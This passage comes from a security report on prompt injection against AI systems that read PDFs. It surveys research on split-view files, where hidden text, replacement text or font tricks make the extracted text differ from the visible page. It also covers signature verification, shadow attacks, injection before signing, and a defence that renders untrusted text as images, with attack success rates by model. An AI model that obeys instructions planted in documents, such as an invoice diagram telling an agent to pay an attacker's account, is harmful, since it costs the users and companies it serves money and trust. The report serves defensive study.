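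An extractor's mistake matters only if it affects what the model tells the user, so for the second stage Liu and Ming wrote realistic one-page documents and submitted them through the APIs of seven commercial services. The services ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3, Grok 4.2 and three models from Chinese companies (GLM-5.1, Qwen-Long and Kimi K2.6). Some tasks asked for a two- or three-sentence summary of a short news article, and the attack succeeded if the summary repeated a claim that appeared only in the extracted text. Others asked a question with a short answer, and the attack succeeded if the model answered from the extracted text instead of the visible page. In one document, the page showed a review code, but the extracted text had three extra characters at the end of the code.

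The researchers sent each file ten times and counted a gap as exposed if any attempt succeeded. By that count, the number of exposed gaps ranged from 12 for Gemini 3 to 21 for GPT-5.4. Few results depended on this low threshold. In the summary task, 69 combinations of service and gap worked at least once, and 65 of those worked at least eight times out of ten. In the question task, 96 of the 100 combinations that worked at least once also worked at least eight times.

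A model might also have invented one of the planted claims or guessed a wrong answer by itself. To check, Liu and Ming removed the gap from every document, left the visible page and the prompt unchanged, and ran 36 combinations of gap and task five times on each of the seven services. None of these 1,260 control runs produced a planted claim or answer, which is strong evidence that the gap caused the wrong outputs. Liu and Ming also read every successful summary and excluded those in which the model merely warned about hidden text.

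If the services handled PDFs during the March 2026 tests as their documentation now describes, at least some of the models received both the extracted text and a page image that contradicted it, and still repeated the text. Sending both versions evidently doesn't make a model compare them.

The counts show only how many of the 25 gaps each service exposes. The 25 are a list of things that can go wrong, not a sample of files that attackers send, and hidden text accounts for nearly half of them. Because an attacker needs only one gap that works, a service that exposes 12 is not necessarily much safer than one that exposes 21, at least against somebody who can test files on it beforehand.

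A more important limit for prompt injection is that Liu and Ming planted only false claims and wrong answers, never commands. Their study tests what text reaches a model and what the model takes as part of the document, but leaves open whether a model would obey an instruction that arrived the same way. A model could repeat a false sentence in a summary and still ignore an order to send money. Most of the models that Ye and colleagues tested did ignore nearly all plain commands.

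The invoice agent could also lose money without any prompt injection. If the text layer contains the attacker's account number where the page shows the supplier's, the agent may pay the wrong account while doing exactly what the clerk asked. Training a model to resist injected commands would not prevent this, because the model has followed no instruction from the attacker.

### The same model behind different ingestion stacks

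Liu and Ming also sent the files to the same models by other routes. The table gives the number of gaps exposed, out of 25, for five of the models.

| Model | Company's own API | Company's web chat | Another company's cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 19 | 15 (Amazon Bedrock) |
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 19 | 17 (Microsoft Azure) |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 0 | – |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | 18 | – |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 14 | – |

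Neither the API nor the web chat was consistently safer. The four gaps that disappeared when GPT-5.4 ran on Azure all depended on the size, position or order of text on the page. Replacement text and misleading font data mostly still worked there, which suggests that Azure's software tidied up odd layouts without checking the text against the page.

Liu and Ming conclude that exposure depends mainly on the ingestion stack and less on the model. The web results alone wouldn't establish this, because a chat product's system prompt and tools could also change how a model responds to the same text. Stronger evidence comes from Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which differ considerably in ability but exposed the same 15 gaps. If the models' judgement had made much difference, the most capable one should have resisted something that worked on the least capable.

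OpenAI's models differed only slightly between versions. GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 each exposed 21 gaps, and GPT-5.5 exposed 18. The three gaps that GPT-5.5 no longer exposed all involved text that was off the page or too small to see, and they were among the four gaps missing on Azure.

Running a model on one's own computer doesn't remove the problem, since the desktop program still has to extract the text. Liu and Ming tested two popular programs, Ollama and LM Studio, by looking for the planted text in the model's input. They found it for 16 gaps in Ollama and 17 in LM Studio. Two of the overrides failed on both programs because their extractors ignore replacement text. An update that added support for it, perhaps to make documents more accessible, could remove that protection.

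A company that buys a document service usually can't find out which extractor it uses. Harmless test files can help, because extractors fail in different and fairly stable ways. Liu and Ming made a four-page PDF whose extracted text distinguished all 16 extraction stacks they tested. Commercial services may use other software to clean up or divide the text, so they would treat such a result there as evidence of how the service behaves, not proof of which extractor it runs. The information a product displays about its own workings isn't fully reliable either. In one test, Kimi's web chat showed that it had used a particular PDF library, but its answer didn't match that library's output.

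### When a long PDF gets different treatment

Gemini 3 scored zero in web chat, the best result in the study, on documents that were all one page long. This result would be expected if the product gave the model only page images, because text that only extractors can read could not then reach the model.

Liu and Ming then lengthened the documents with harmless filler pages before the page with the attack. At 40 and 80 pages, Gemini's web chat still exposed none of the 25 gaps. At 120 pages it exposed 21, including every override and every kind of hidden text. The user saw no indication on the screen that anything had changed.

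The researchers infer that the product switched to the text layer somewhere between 80 and 120 pages. They could not inspect Google's software, and they suggest cost only as a likely motive. It is plausible because, by Anthropic's formula, 120 pages like the A4 scan in the earlier example would need about 250,000 visual tokens. Google's models can use fewer per page, but in any system, processing page images costs more as the number of pages grows.

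The Claude app's documented switch at 100 pages only removes the page images, because the app already extracts text from shorter files. In Gemini's web chat, the longer file apparently added a text layer that had been absent before. Testing only short files would therefore have revealed the danger from hidden text in Claude, but suggested there was none in Gemini.

Of the protections Liu and Ming examined, consistently using page images is still the strongest against split-view files. It doesn't block the sentence in the invoice's diagram, because the diagram is part of the page image. A company that switched from text extraction to page images would block hidden text but start letting in text from pictures.

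### Filters and a scanner

Some extraction tools try to remove hidden text before a model receives it. OpenDataLoader was the only publicly available extractor in the study whose makers advertised filters against prompt injection. In the configuration Liu and Ming tested, it removed three of the 11 kinds of hidden text and let eight through. It also exposed one override and two reading-order splits. A filter for invisible text can't detect those, because all the text involved is visible.

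Kimi's service also seemed to filter hidden text. It mostly dropped hidden paragraphs that stood alone, but it often kept a few hidden characters attached to a visible line, which could be enough to change an account number.

Liu and Ming wrote a scanner that checks a PDF's structure, rather than the meaning of its text, for features that can make the extracted text differ from the visible page, such as replacement text, switched-off layers and incomplete font tables. On academic papers, it averaged less than 0.3 seconds per file, compared with more than 20 seconds for rendering the pages and running OCR.

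The scanner flagged the test files for all 25 gaps, but each rule was written to catch its corresponding gap, so this mostly shows that the rules work as intended. It also flagged five of seven samples from a third-party prompt-injection toolkit. The two it missed hid text in the file's metadata and in invisible Unicode characters, which the scanner doesn't cover. Nobody has reported how well it detects gaps outside the catalogue.

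The evidence on false alarms is better. Liu and Ming ran the scanner on 5,000 PDFs from the web and 4,722 academic papers, which they presumed harmless. The table gives the share of files with at least one high-confidence finding in each family.

| Family | Web PDFs | Academic papers |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic override | 0.46% | 0.02% |
| Hidden text | 0.28% | 0.04% |
| Reading order | 0.00% | 0.00% |
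| Font decoding | 0.24% | 6.81% |

At the rates for web PDFs, a company that received 10,000 files a month would have to check no more than about 98 of them. A publisher handling 10,000 academic papers might have to check nearly 700, almost all because of their fonts. TeX, a typesetting system many scientists use, often produces fonts without a table of characters. The researchers inspected 30 of the font findings by hand and found nothing suspicious.

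They recommend using the scanner to decide which files need a closer look, not to block files automatically, and they suggest comparing the two readings as a longer-term defence. The reviewers who accepted the paper for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy also cautioned that the scanner's rules are fixed, so a user can't make it stricter or more lenient, and that a file containing one of the gaps may be safe to give to a model.

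## What does a signature on a PDF tell an agent?

Suppose the supplier's invoice carries a digital signature, and the company's software finds it valid. The signature covers the whole file, including the sentence in the diagram, so it would be valid with or without an attack. The clerk might still see it as a reason to let the agent pay.

A digital signature is a cryptographic value showing that a particular key signed particular bytes and that those bytes have not changed since. It helps against a criminal who alters a genuine invoice on its way to the company, but does very little against a supplier who wrote the malicious instruction into the invoice before signing it.

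### How a PDF signature works

The signer has two mathematically linked keys, a private key that is kept secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign a file, software calculates a hash, which is a short number that depends on every byte the software reads, and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. *Hiding Malicious Content in PDF Documents* (2012) explains that if anyone changes the file afterwards, the recipient's software calculates a different hash and the signature check fails.

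The signature is stored inside the PDF and can't cover itself, so the software leaves a gap for it and records which bytes on either side it has hashed. If B₁ and B₂ are the bytes before and after the gap, then:

h = H( B₁ ∥ B₂ )

s = Sign( private key, h )

The recipient's software hashes the same byte ranges in the file it received to get h′, then runs Verify(public key, h′, s), which returns true or false.

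In a 10,000-byte invoice whose signature occupies bytes 6,000 to 7,999, the signed ranges are the first 6,000 bytes and the last 2,000. These ranges contain everything that produces the page image and the text layer, so changing one digit of the account number would make the check fail. The calculation doesn't depend on what the words mean, so the software signs an honest invoice and a fraudulent one in the same way.

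A true result identifies only a key. The file includes a certificate to connect that key with a company, and the certificate contains the public key and the owner's identity. According to Adobe's *Digital Signature User Guide*, the recipient must have chosen to trust either the signer's certificate or the certificate of an organisation that issued it, and Acrobat also checks whether the signer's certificate has been revoked. Two companies that trust different issuers can therefore get different results for the same file.

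Even when every signature check succeeds, the recipient doesn't know whether the invoice is accurate or whether its text is safe to give to a model. A signature also doesn't give the signer any authority over the agent, so a supplier that signs an invoice still has no right to tell the customer's agent to skip a check.

Signatures can still help in the hardest version of the deployment diagram example, where an outsider adds a box to the team's drawing. If the release manager had signed the drawing and the agent's software accepted only files signed with the manager's key, the outsider could not have changed it unnoticed. The user would still have to decide which of the manager's instructions the agent should carry out.

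### When the attacker signs the file

A dishonest supplier can put an instruction to the agent in a diagram in an invoice, then sign the invoice with its own key. Verification will correctly report a valid signature from that supplier and no later changes. This gives the company reliable evidence of who sent the attack, which could be useful in court, but it wouldn't stop the agent from following the instruction.

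An attacker who isn't a supplier can also sign a PDF. According to Adobe's *Digital signatures overview*, Acrobat accepts digital IDs that users create themselves as well as certificates from outside providers. An attacker could create an ID under a name very similar to the supplier's and sign a fake invoice with it. A program that checked only the mathematics would accept the file, because the hash would match and the signature would match the key. A well-configured program would warn that the certificate wasn't trusted.

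Using a well-known signing service doesn't solve this problem. In November 2024, criminals were using DocuSign, an online service for sending and signing documents, to send fake invoices in the names of brands such as Norton and PayPal (Vumetric, *DocuSign's Envelopes API abused to send realistic fake invoices*, 2024). According to SecurityWeek's *DocuSign Abused to Deliver Fake Invoices*, they opened real, paid accounts and made templates that imitated the brands' documents. The emails came from DocuSign itself and contained no malicious links or attachments, so spam filters let them through.

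The criminals wanted one of the victim's employees to sign the invoice so that they could send the signed copy to the finance department as proof that somebody had approved the payment. Wallarm, the security company that reported the fraud in *Attackers abuse DocuSign API to send authentic looking invoices at scale*, concluded from the number and duration of the complaints that the senders had automated the fraud.

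TechRadar's *DocuSign Envelops API hijacked to send out fake invoices* reports that DocuSign said it had systems and staff to prevent misuse but would not describe them. It also quotes a security specialist who doubted that the campaign would be very successful. Neither TechRadar nor SecurityWeek gave a figure for losses. The fraud targeted people, but an agent told to trust invoices that came through DocuSign with an employee's signature would have been vulnerable too, because both the service and the signature were genuine.

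### When an honest signer has not seen everything

The person who signs a PDF often isn't the person who made it. An employee or outside designer may prepare a supplier's invoice, which a manager there then checks on screen and signs. If the designer has added an invisible sentence to the text layer, the manager signs that too, because the software hashes the file's bytes rather than the page as displayed.

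Verification again reports a valid signature and no changes. This time the signer is honest, and even a check of the supplier's reputation would find nothing wrong. The signature protects the hidden sentence from alteration just as it protects the price.

Mainka, Mladenov and colleagues (2020) point out in *Attacks bypassing the signature validation in PDF* that the signer need not be a person. An attacker can upload a file to an online signing service and get it back signed, possibly without anyone reading it first.

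A file's appearance can also change while its bytes stay the same. *Hiding Malicious Content in PDF Documents* gives the example of a quotation that updates itself with the latest exchange rates. The signature remains valid, although the signer may have seen a different price. Mainka and colleagues found that PDF viewers either blocked content from outside sources or warned about it. An agent's ingestion stack may or may not run such content, depending on the software, and a stack that ignores it could give the model an old price.

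### When somebody adds to the file after signing

Software can add to a PDF without changing the existing bytes by appending a new section, called an incremental update, to the end of the file. Two parties who sign a contract in turn rely on this, because the second signature would otherwise invalidate the first.

Suppose somebody appends 500 bytes to the signed invoice. The file is now 10,500 bytes long, but the signature still covers the same ranges within the first 10,000, so the hash matches and Verify returns true. But the appended bytes can replace parts of the page, and a viewer normally shows the latest version.

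To catch this, the software also has to detect that the file continues past the signed ranges and check whether the addition is acceptable. Depending on how its developers wrote that check, it might report the signature as invalid, as valid with later changes, or simply as valid. The first signature does not protect the appended bytes.

BFO, a developer of PDF software, complains in *Imperfect PDF Digital Signatures* (2019) that nobody has defined exactly which changes to a signed PDF are allowed. In the early years, according to BFO, someone could replace every page after signing, and Acrobat would tell the user that the file had changed and offer to show the signed version. This was crude, but it left no doubt about whether anything had changed. Later software tried to distinguish harmless changes from dangerous ones, so users saw fewer warnings, but attackers could look for ways around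 the rules.

An agent can also go wrong when one program verifies the signature on the first 10,000 bytes of the invoice and another extracts text from all 10,500. If the two programs don't exchange information, the harness verifies the signature on one version of the invoice and gives the model a different one.

### The shadow attacks of 2020

In 2019, researchers showed that they could alter signed PDFs without most viewers detecting the change, and the vendors fixed the faults. *Shadow Attacks* (Mainka, Mladenov and Rohlmann, 2021) then described an attacker who hides material in the file before the honest signer receives it, and changes the file again after it is signed. The signature already covers the hidden material, so the later change can be small and look harmless.

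They described three classes of attack. In a Hide attack, something harmless covers the real content while the signer reads the page, and the attacker removes the cover after the person signs. In a Replace attack, the attacker changes a part of the file that PDF viewers treat as harmless but that affects what appears on the page. In one example, the signer approved a donation to a charity, and the recipient saw the attacker's bank details on a page that otherwise looked the same. In a Hide-and-Replace attack, the file contains a complete second version of the content, and the attacker makes the PDF viewer show that version instead.

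The researchers tested 29 PDF viewers on Windows, macOS and Linux, counting versions for different operating systems separately. Sixteen, including Adobe Acrobat and Foxit Reader, showed the altered content and reported the signature as valid for at least one class of attack, and 12 of them did so for all three classes. Another ten gave the same warning for an attack as for a legitimate second signature, so a user could not tell them apart. Only three avoided both problems.

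The results also depended on the operating system. On macOS, Master PDF Editor and two other programs reported an invalid signature whenever a file had an incremental update, and none of the attacks worked. The Windows versions of the same programs reported valid signatures.

Germany's federal cybersecurity agency helped Mainka and colleagues contact the vendors, and by 7 December 2020 the team could confirm fixes for 15 of the 26 affected applications. The other 11 remained unfixed, including five that had received no software update at all, and some vendors hadn't replied in more than seven months. Adobe said its software now compared the document with and without the update made after signing. LibreOffice began telling users that a file was only partially signed if it had been extended after signing. These results describe software from 2020 and don't show which viewers are safe now.

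The study's results also provide little evidence about agents, which probably rely on programming libraries to ingest PDFs. The study excluded these libraries because a shadow attack succeeds when a person sees the wrong page, and the libraries check or process PDFs without displaying them.

A Hide attack may work on a system that reads the text layer even if the attacker never removes the cover. The researchers note that text under the cover is still in the file, where a search function can find it. An extractor might therefore pass it to the model as soon as the document is signed. Nobody would have changed the file since signing, so even a viewer that could detect every later change would find none. A font-based Replace attack could have the opposite result, because text copied from the file still contains the original characters. A model reading only text might get the account number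 that the signer approved, while the clerk sees the attacker's.

### When the signature is only a drawing

A PDF can contain a picture of a handwritten signature, which anyone can copy from an old contract and paste onto an invoice. Anyone can also add a box with a green tick and the words "digitally signed", or a sentence claiming that the finance department has verified the document.

Verification software finds no digital signature in such a file, so it has nothing to check. Anyone could have changed any part of the invoice at any time. A badly written program might treat the absence of an error as a pass, so the harness needs to distinguish "no signature" from "valid signature".

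Genuine digital signatures often have a visible mark too. Adobe's *Signature Creation Workflow and Configuration Options* treats this mark, called the appearance, as a separate element that users can create or administrators can supply. A digital signature can work without one. The page image given to a vision-language model may therefore show a signature when the file is unsigned, or show none when the file is digitally signed.

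Refusing every unsigned document would be impractical in many offices. *TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints* (2026) notes that most certificates people exchange today are unsigned. (Here "certificates" means documents that an issuer gives out, not the cryptographic certificates that contain public keys.) So a missing signature is not much evidence of an attack by itself.

### Whether the model learns the result

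A PDF viewer shows the verification result in its own interface, usually in a bar or panel beside the page. When an ingestion stack converts the page into an image, the model therefore receives any visible signature mark but not the verification result. Text extraction likewise returns the words in the mark, whether the signature is valid, invalid or absent.

The model can't do the cryptography itself. *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Applications* (2023) proposed signing messages between users and language models, with separate software in front of the model because the model could neither sign nor verify them. An agent that can run code could call a verification program if it had the original file and not just the converted pages.

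The provider documentation discussed earlier describes the model's input as extracted text and page images, so somebody would have to add the result of a signature check. A developer can check whether a product includes it by repeating the two-copy test for text in images with a signed PDF and a copy whose title field has been slightly changed. The change breaks the signature but leaves the pages the same.

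If the harness does add the result of the signature check, it should be specific. "Verified" could lead a model or a clerk to think that somebody had checked the invoice's claims. Stating that the bytes haven't changed since a named supplier signed them, and that the file has no later additions, makes this mistake less likely. The notice has to come from the harness, because an attacker can write a convincing one into a PDF. Ye and colleagues found that text written in a user's style could partly override the tags marking its source, so even a correctly placed notice can't be relied on to stop the model from following instructions in the supplier's text. Ordinary software can act on the result more dependably, for example by holding any invoice whose signature fails.

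### The nearest experiment

No published experiment appears to have given agents signed PDFs containing injected instructions, so the argument about PDFs rests on how signatures work. The closest evidence is *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which studied signed messages passed from one agent to another.

In their system, one model read a user's request and wrote a manifest, a list of the requirements that the final decision had to meet. Ordinary code signed the manifest. Other models then proposed settings and made the decision, and code checked the decision against the manifest. The tasks were synthetic and included decisions about access to IT systems and approval of spending. The researchers counted a run as unsafe if the system went ahead with a decision that broke one of the user's original requirements.

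They attacked the manifest at two points. In one attack, an intermediary altered a requirement after signing. In the other, they added one hostile line to the text that the first model read before writing the manifest. The table gives the share of unsafe runs with signed manifests.

| Model | No attack | Manifest altered after signing | Injection before signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 0% | 37.5% |
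| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 0% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 0% | 97.2% |

When the intermediary changed a requirement in an unsigned manifest, the system using Qwen3-8B made an unsafe decision in 79.2% of runs. With signed manifests it made none, mostly because it refused to continue, so an attacker could still block the work.

The signature gave no protection against injection that happened before signing. All 129 signed manifests from those runs passed verification, even though the injection had removed or changed the targeted requirement in 62.5% of Qwen3-8B's manifests and all of gpt-oss-20b's. Every unsafe decision in the signed runs came from a manifest that was already wrong when the code signed it.

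The cryptography worked as intended, and a stronger algorithm would have made no difference to the 129. The original runs used a secret key shared by the signing and checking code, so Chen and colleagues later repeated the checks with public-key signatures and got the same results. They also changed single bytes in 900 copies and signed 600 with another agent's key, and all of these failed verification.

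These manifests were short, structured lists rather than PDFs, and the signer was a program following a model's output. The models were fairly small, and the injected lines came from three fixed templates. The percentages therefore can't be applied to invoices. But with both manifests and invoices, the attack comes before signing, so verification succeeds. A model that writes a corrupted list for signing is in much the same position as a manager who signs an invoice without seeing the hidden sentence.

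Chen and colleagues also tested checks to run before signing, including one that looked for requirements in the request that were missing from the manifest. On the recorded runs, the checks stopped every unsafe decision caused by injection, but they also blocked 45.8% of harmless requests with Qwen3-8B, 11.1% with gpt-oss-20b and 22.2% with gemma-4-12b. The researchers based some of the checks' word lists on the attack templates, so they regard even these results as a best case.

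Payments by agents have a similar gap. AP2, a protocol for agents that shop, uses signed records of what the user or agent has agreed to buy. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), as summarised by Chen and colleagues, finds that text in a product description can steer an agent into filling a cart the user never wanted, and that the cart then receives a valid signature.

### Verify the original, then convert a copy

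A company may want to clean incoming PDFs before its agent reads them, for example by removing hidden text or turning every page into an image. But these changes can invalidate the signature. *A Technique for the Detection of PDF Tampering or Forgery* (Grobler, Makura and Venter, 2025) describes two ways software can change a PDF, by rewriting the whole file or by appending an update.

Rewriting the file to remove the hidden text changes the signed bytes, so the hash no longer matches and the supplier's signature fails. It would fail the same way if a criminal had changed the account number, so the failure doesn't show whether a change was helpful or harmful. Appending an update leaves the signed bytes alone, but the hidden text stays in the file and some extractors may return it. The company can't repair the signature, because only the supplier has the private key. It could sign the cleaned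 copy with its own key, but that would show only that the company made the copy.

The conflict goes away if the software does things in the right order:

1. It saves the file exactly as it arrived.
2. It verifies the signature on that file, including the certificate, the byte ranges and any later additions.
3. If there are additions, it recovers the signed version by removing everything appended after the signature, and compares the two. Mainka and colleagues built this comparison into a tool for detecting shadow attacks. A person can review any difference that matters.
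4. It makes the cleaned copy from the version that passed, and gives the model that copy.
5. It stores the original with the verification result, so that the company can later prove what the supplier signed.

The cleaned copy won't have a valid signature, but it doesn't need one as long as the harness can trace it to the original. Cleaning the file before checking the signature would make every signed invoice look tampered with, and the clerk would soon learn to ignore the warning. A mail gateway that rewrites attachments for security can cause the same problem. If it does, the verification software needs a copy from before the gateway. Neither checking the signature nor cleaning the file removes the sentence from the diagram.

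## Do models obey an instruction in an image as readily as one in text?

In most published comparisons, vision-language models carry out an injected command less often when it appears in an image than when the same words appear as text. Researchers call this difference the modality gap. It is large in some models and close to zero in others, and it also depends on what the command asks for.

### Two views that seem to conflict

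Many researchers think models are more vulnerable to images than to text. Developers mainly use text examples to train models to refuse harmful requests, so a model may comply with a request in an image that it would refuse in text.

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang and colleagues) argues almost the reverse about injected instructions. Developers also teach models to follow instructions mainly with typed examples, whereas images appear in training as things to describe or answer questions about. A model should therefore be less likely to follow an instruction in an image.

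Both views can be right, because following instructions and refusing harmful requests are different behaviours. A model carries out a request only if it treats the words as an instruction and doesn't refuse. If it learned both behaviours from text, both may be weaker with images. Putting a request in an image could then help an attacker if the model would have refused it as text, but make the attack less likely to work if the model would have followed it.

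Putting an instruction in an image instead of text can make a jailbreak more likely to succeed but a prompt injection less likely to, even with the same model. In a jailbreak, the user tells the model to do what the image says, so the model nearly always treats the words as an instruction. To use invented numbers, if it refuses 90% of harmful requests in text but only 70% in images, the attacker's success rate rises from 10% to 30%. In the invoice case, the request isn't one the model would refuse, so the attack succeeds whenever the model treats a stranger's words as an instruction. That might happen 70% of the time when the words are typed and 5% of the time when they are in an image.

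### Harmful requests shown as images

*Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) summarises two well-known tests that support the first view. In FigStep, harmful prompts drawn as images succeeded 82.5% of the time on six open-source models. In MM-SafetyBench, attacks using drawn words raised the success rate from 5% to 77%. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (Lee, Yoon and Kim, 2026) reports a more recent test, which moved whole harmful requests from text into images. Three open models, from the Qwen, InternVL and LLaVA families, complied 11.6 percentage points more often on average when the request was in an image.

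Two 2026 papers also offer evidence from inside the models. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues looked for individual neurons that cause refusals in ten vision-language models. For typed requests they found an average of 88 per model, less than 0.01% of the total, and suppressing them cut refusals by 9 to 33 points. For harmful images they found zero to nine, and suppressing those had no consistent effect. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* describes a similar pattern in two models. When the unsafe image and the underlying intent stayed the same, explicitly harmful wording in the typed prompt greatly increased the model's internal tendency to refuse.

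A vision model that reads well apparently applies some of the refusal training it received on text to words in an image. Li and her co-authors showed the ten models harmful content along with a neutral typed question. The models refused in 10–93% of cases when the content was an ordinary picture, and in 61–100% when it was written out in the image.

Balakrishnan et al. gave four models 1,000 harmful prompts as text and as images, with the companies' external filters switched off. The difference in compliance varied by model. GPT-4o complied with 36% of the text prompts and at most 8% of the image prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 47% of the text prompts and 22% of the image prompts, and Mistral-Large-3 with 85% and 75%. For Qwen3-VL-4B the two rates were almost equal. Many of the prompts used tricks that other researchers had developed to defeat refusals in text, and some of these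 worked less well in images, so the results partly reflect how well those tricks transfer to images.

Even a blank image can make a model more cautious. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that attached the same blank picture to 100 harmless requests that touched on deception or harassment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 12% of them without the picture and 63% with it. Two of the other three commercial models also refused far more often, while three open models showed no such effect. On harmful requests, the blank picture reduced compliance by 5 to 18 points. Developers evidently have not trained all models to refuse in the same way when an image is present, so images are the weak point of only some models.

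None of these tests involved a stranger's instruction in a document. Balakrishnan's typed prompt directed the model to follow the instructions in the image. The tests therefore measure whether models refuse a request, but the company with the invoice needs to know whether a model would obey a stranger's instruction in it.

### Instructions in text and image at the same time

In 2023, most models could hardly follow an instruction written in an image. In *Text as Images*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2023) moved the questions in eight sets of picture questions from the typed prompt into the picture. On one set, the score of LLaVA-1.5, a leading open model, fell from 61.27 to 0.38. GPT-4V did about as well on most sets either way, which suggests that reading ability explained part of the difference.

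On the same benchmark, a small LLaVA model's score rose from 0 to 14 when the researchers added a typed line telling it to answer the question in the image. So the model could already read some of the questions but hadn't treated them as something to answer. Training a similar model on about 846,000 examples with the instruction in the image closed most of the gap.

Zhang and colleagues gave six current models single harmless instructions, either typed or drawn in an image, and the models followed nearly all of them in both forms. They then gave the models two instructions that no response could satisfy together, such as a typed one to reply in French and a drawn one to reply in German. They wrote 21 pairs, varied which instruction was typed and which came first, and ran each combination five times, for 420 queries per model.

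All six models followed the typed instruction more often than the one drawn in the image. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed it about twice as often, and Kimi-K2.6 about 300 times as often. The ratio for Kimi-K2.6 is imprecise because the model followed the drawn instruction only about once in 420 queries, and one or two more cases would have cut the ratio by half or more. An inability to read text in images can't explain the difference, since the models could follow drawn instructions when those appeared alone.

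### Pictionary, a defence that turns text into images

Zhang and colleagues used the gap to build a defence called Pictionary. The harness renders each untrusted document or tool result as an image of black text on a white background, without filtering or rewording it, and gives the model the image instead of the text. It renders every tool result because it usually can't tell which ones an attacker could have written. The system prompt, the user's request and the tool descriptions stay as text.

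The researchers tested this with two benchmarks. DirectInject, which they built, combines four documents with 14 unwanted tool calls, and an attack succeeds if the model calls the tool, even with the wrong details. AgentDojo gives agents multi-step tasks in simulated banking, office, travel and messaging software, and an attack succeeds only if it achieves its exact goal. The researchers prepared seven fixed attack wordings and ran them on ten models.

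Testing only fixed wordings can make a defence look better than it is, so the researchers also let attackers adapt. One program learned short additions to an attack by trial and error, and another used a language model to propose and refine whole attacks. Seven human experts also spent 144 hours on the banking tasks, for about $20,000. The researchers then replayed every attack found and counted the defence as having failed a test case if any of them worked. The table gives attack success rates with ordinary text and with Pictionary.

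| Model | DirectInject, fixed attacks | AgentDojo, fixed attacks | AgentDojo banking, all adaptive attacks pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.4% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 14.3% → 11.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% → 0% | 1.5% → 0.8% | 97.6% → 9.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% → 0% | 0.8% → 0% | 19.0% → 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0% → 0% | 29.2% → 7.7% | 83.3% → 31.0% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 14.3% → 0% | 14.6% → 0% | – |
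| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.4% → 7.1% | 50.8% → 12.3% | 77.8% → 40.0% |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 96.4% → 58.9% | 60.8% → 22.3% | – |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% → 64.3% | 32.3% → 23.8% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2% → 55.4% | 83.1% → 41.5% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% → 46.4% | 90.0% → 49.2% | 100% → 97.8% |

Pictionary never made a model more vulnerable in these tests. It stopped every fixed attack on DirectInject for five models, one of which had already resisted them all without it. More than half of the attacks still worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

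The defence looks weaker against adaptive attacks. For GPT-5.4 mini on DirectInject, where only the two programs attacked, the pooled success rate fell from 100% to 17.8%, compared with 0% under the fixed attacks. On the banking tasks, where the human experts also attacked, it fell from 83.3% to 31.0%. The defence would barely hinder an attacker who can keep trying against Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. It also did little for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which were already fairly resistant to typed attacks. Each improved by only one test case out of fewer than 50.

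Zhang and colleagues also used three new attack wordings to compare Pictionary with three earlier defences that detect or remove injected text. Pictionary let through 3.6% of attacks on each of three models. DataFilter, the best of the earlier defences, let through between 12.5% and 32.1%. The researchers didn't adapt the attacks to each defence, so the comparison can't show how the four would rank against an attacker who did.

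### What Pictionary costs

For tasks that depend on the general meaning of a document, performance drops only slightly when models read images instead of text. With no attack present, all ten models answered every DirectInject question correctly in both text and image form. In long customer-service conversations, the three models tested lost 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points. On AgentDojo under attack, the change in completed tasks ranged from a loss of 14.4 points for Grok 4.3 to a gain of 9.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gain came partly because attacks garbled the model's answer less often when they arrived as images than as text.

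Exact copying is harder. On a set of real software bugs, Kimi-K2.6 fixed 65% with or without Pictionary, but with it GPT-5.4 mini dropped from 66% to 56% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 66% to 57%. To edit a file, the model has to quote the line it wants to change, and one missing underscore makes the edit fail. The share of Haiku's edits that failed because the quoted text wasn't in the file rose from 0.8% to 37.4%. Haiku could often try again, so its final score fell much less.

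An invoice agent has to copy account numbers, and these caused errors too. Haiku correctly transcribed 99.4% of all words in drawn AgentDojo pages, but only 92.7% of those that contained a digit, an email address or a web address. It tended to write the wrong number of digits when one was repeated many times. The test account numbers were unusually repetitive, so real ones may be easier to copy. A company using Pictionary would still want ordinary software to compare each account number with the original text before any payment.

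Such errors might also have made Pictionary look safer on AgentDojo, where a payment to a misread account doesn't count as a successful attack. When the researchers also counted harmful attempts with wrong details, attack success rates for images rose by at most 6.2 points, so these errors don't explain most of the protection.

In the settings measured, running the agents cost 26–55% more per task with images than with text. The tool results used many more tokens as images, but the instructions and tool descriptions, which make up much of an agent's input, stayed the same.

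### Does the gap come from instruction tuning?

Developers train a base model to predict text and then tune it to follow instructions. If the tuning creates the gap between typed and drawn attacks, base models should show little of it. Zhang and colleagues compared four base models with their tuned versions on DirectInject. In Qwen3.5-9B, tuning raised the success rate from 2.4% to 69.0% for typed attacks and from 0% to 4.8% for drawn ones. In InternVL3.5-1B, the typed rate rose from 14.3% to 90.5% while the drawn rate stayed at 0%.

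One of the four, InternVL3.5-38B, fits less neatly. Its base version already followed 50.0% of typed attacks and 2.4% of drawn ones, and tuning changed both rates only slightly, so tuning can't have created the gap. The researchers accept that the comparison supports only the weaker claim that tuning widens the gap, and that the two versions of a model can differ in other ways.

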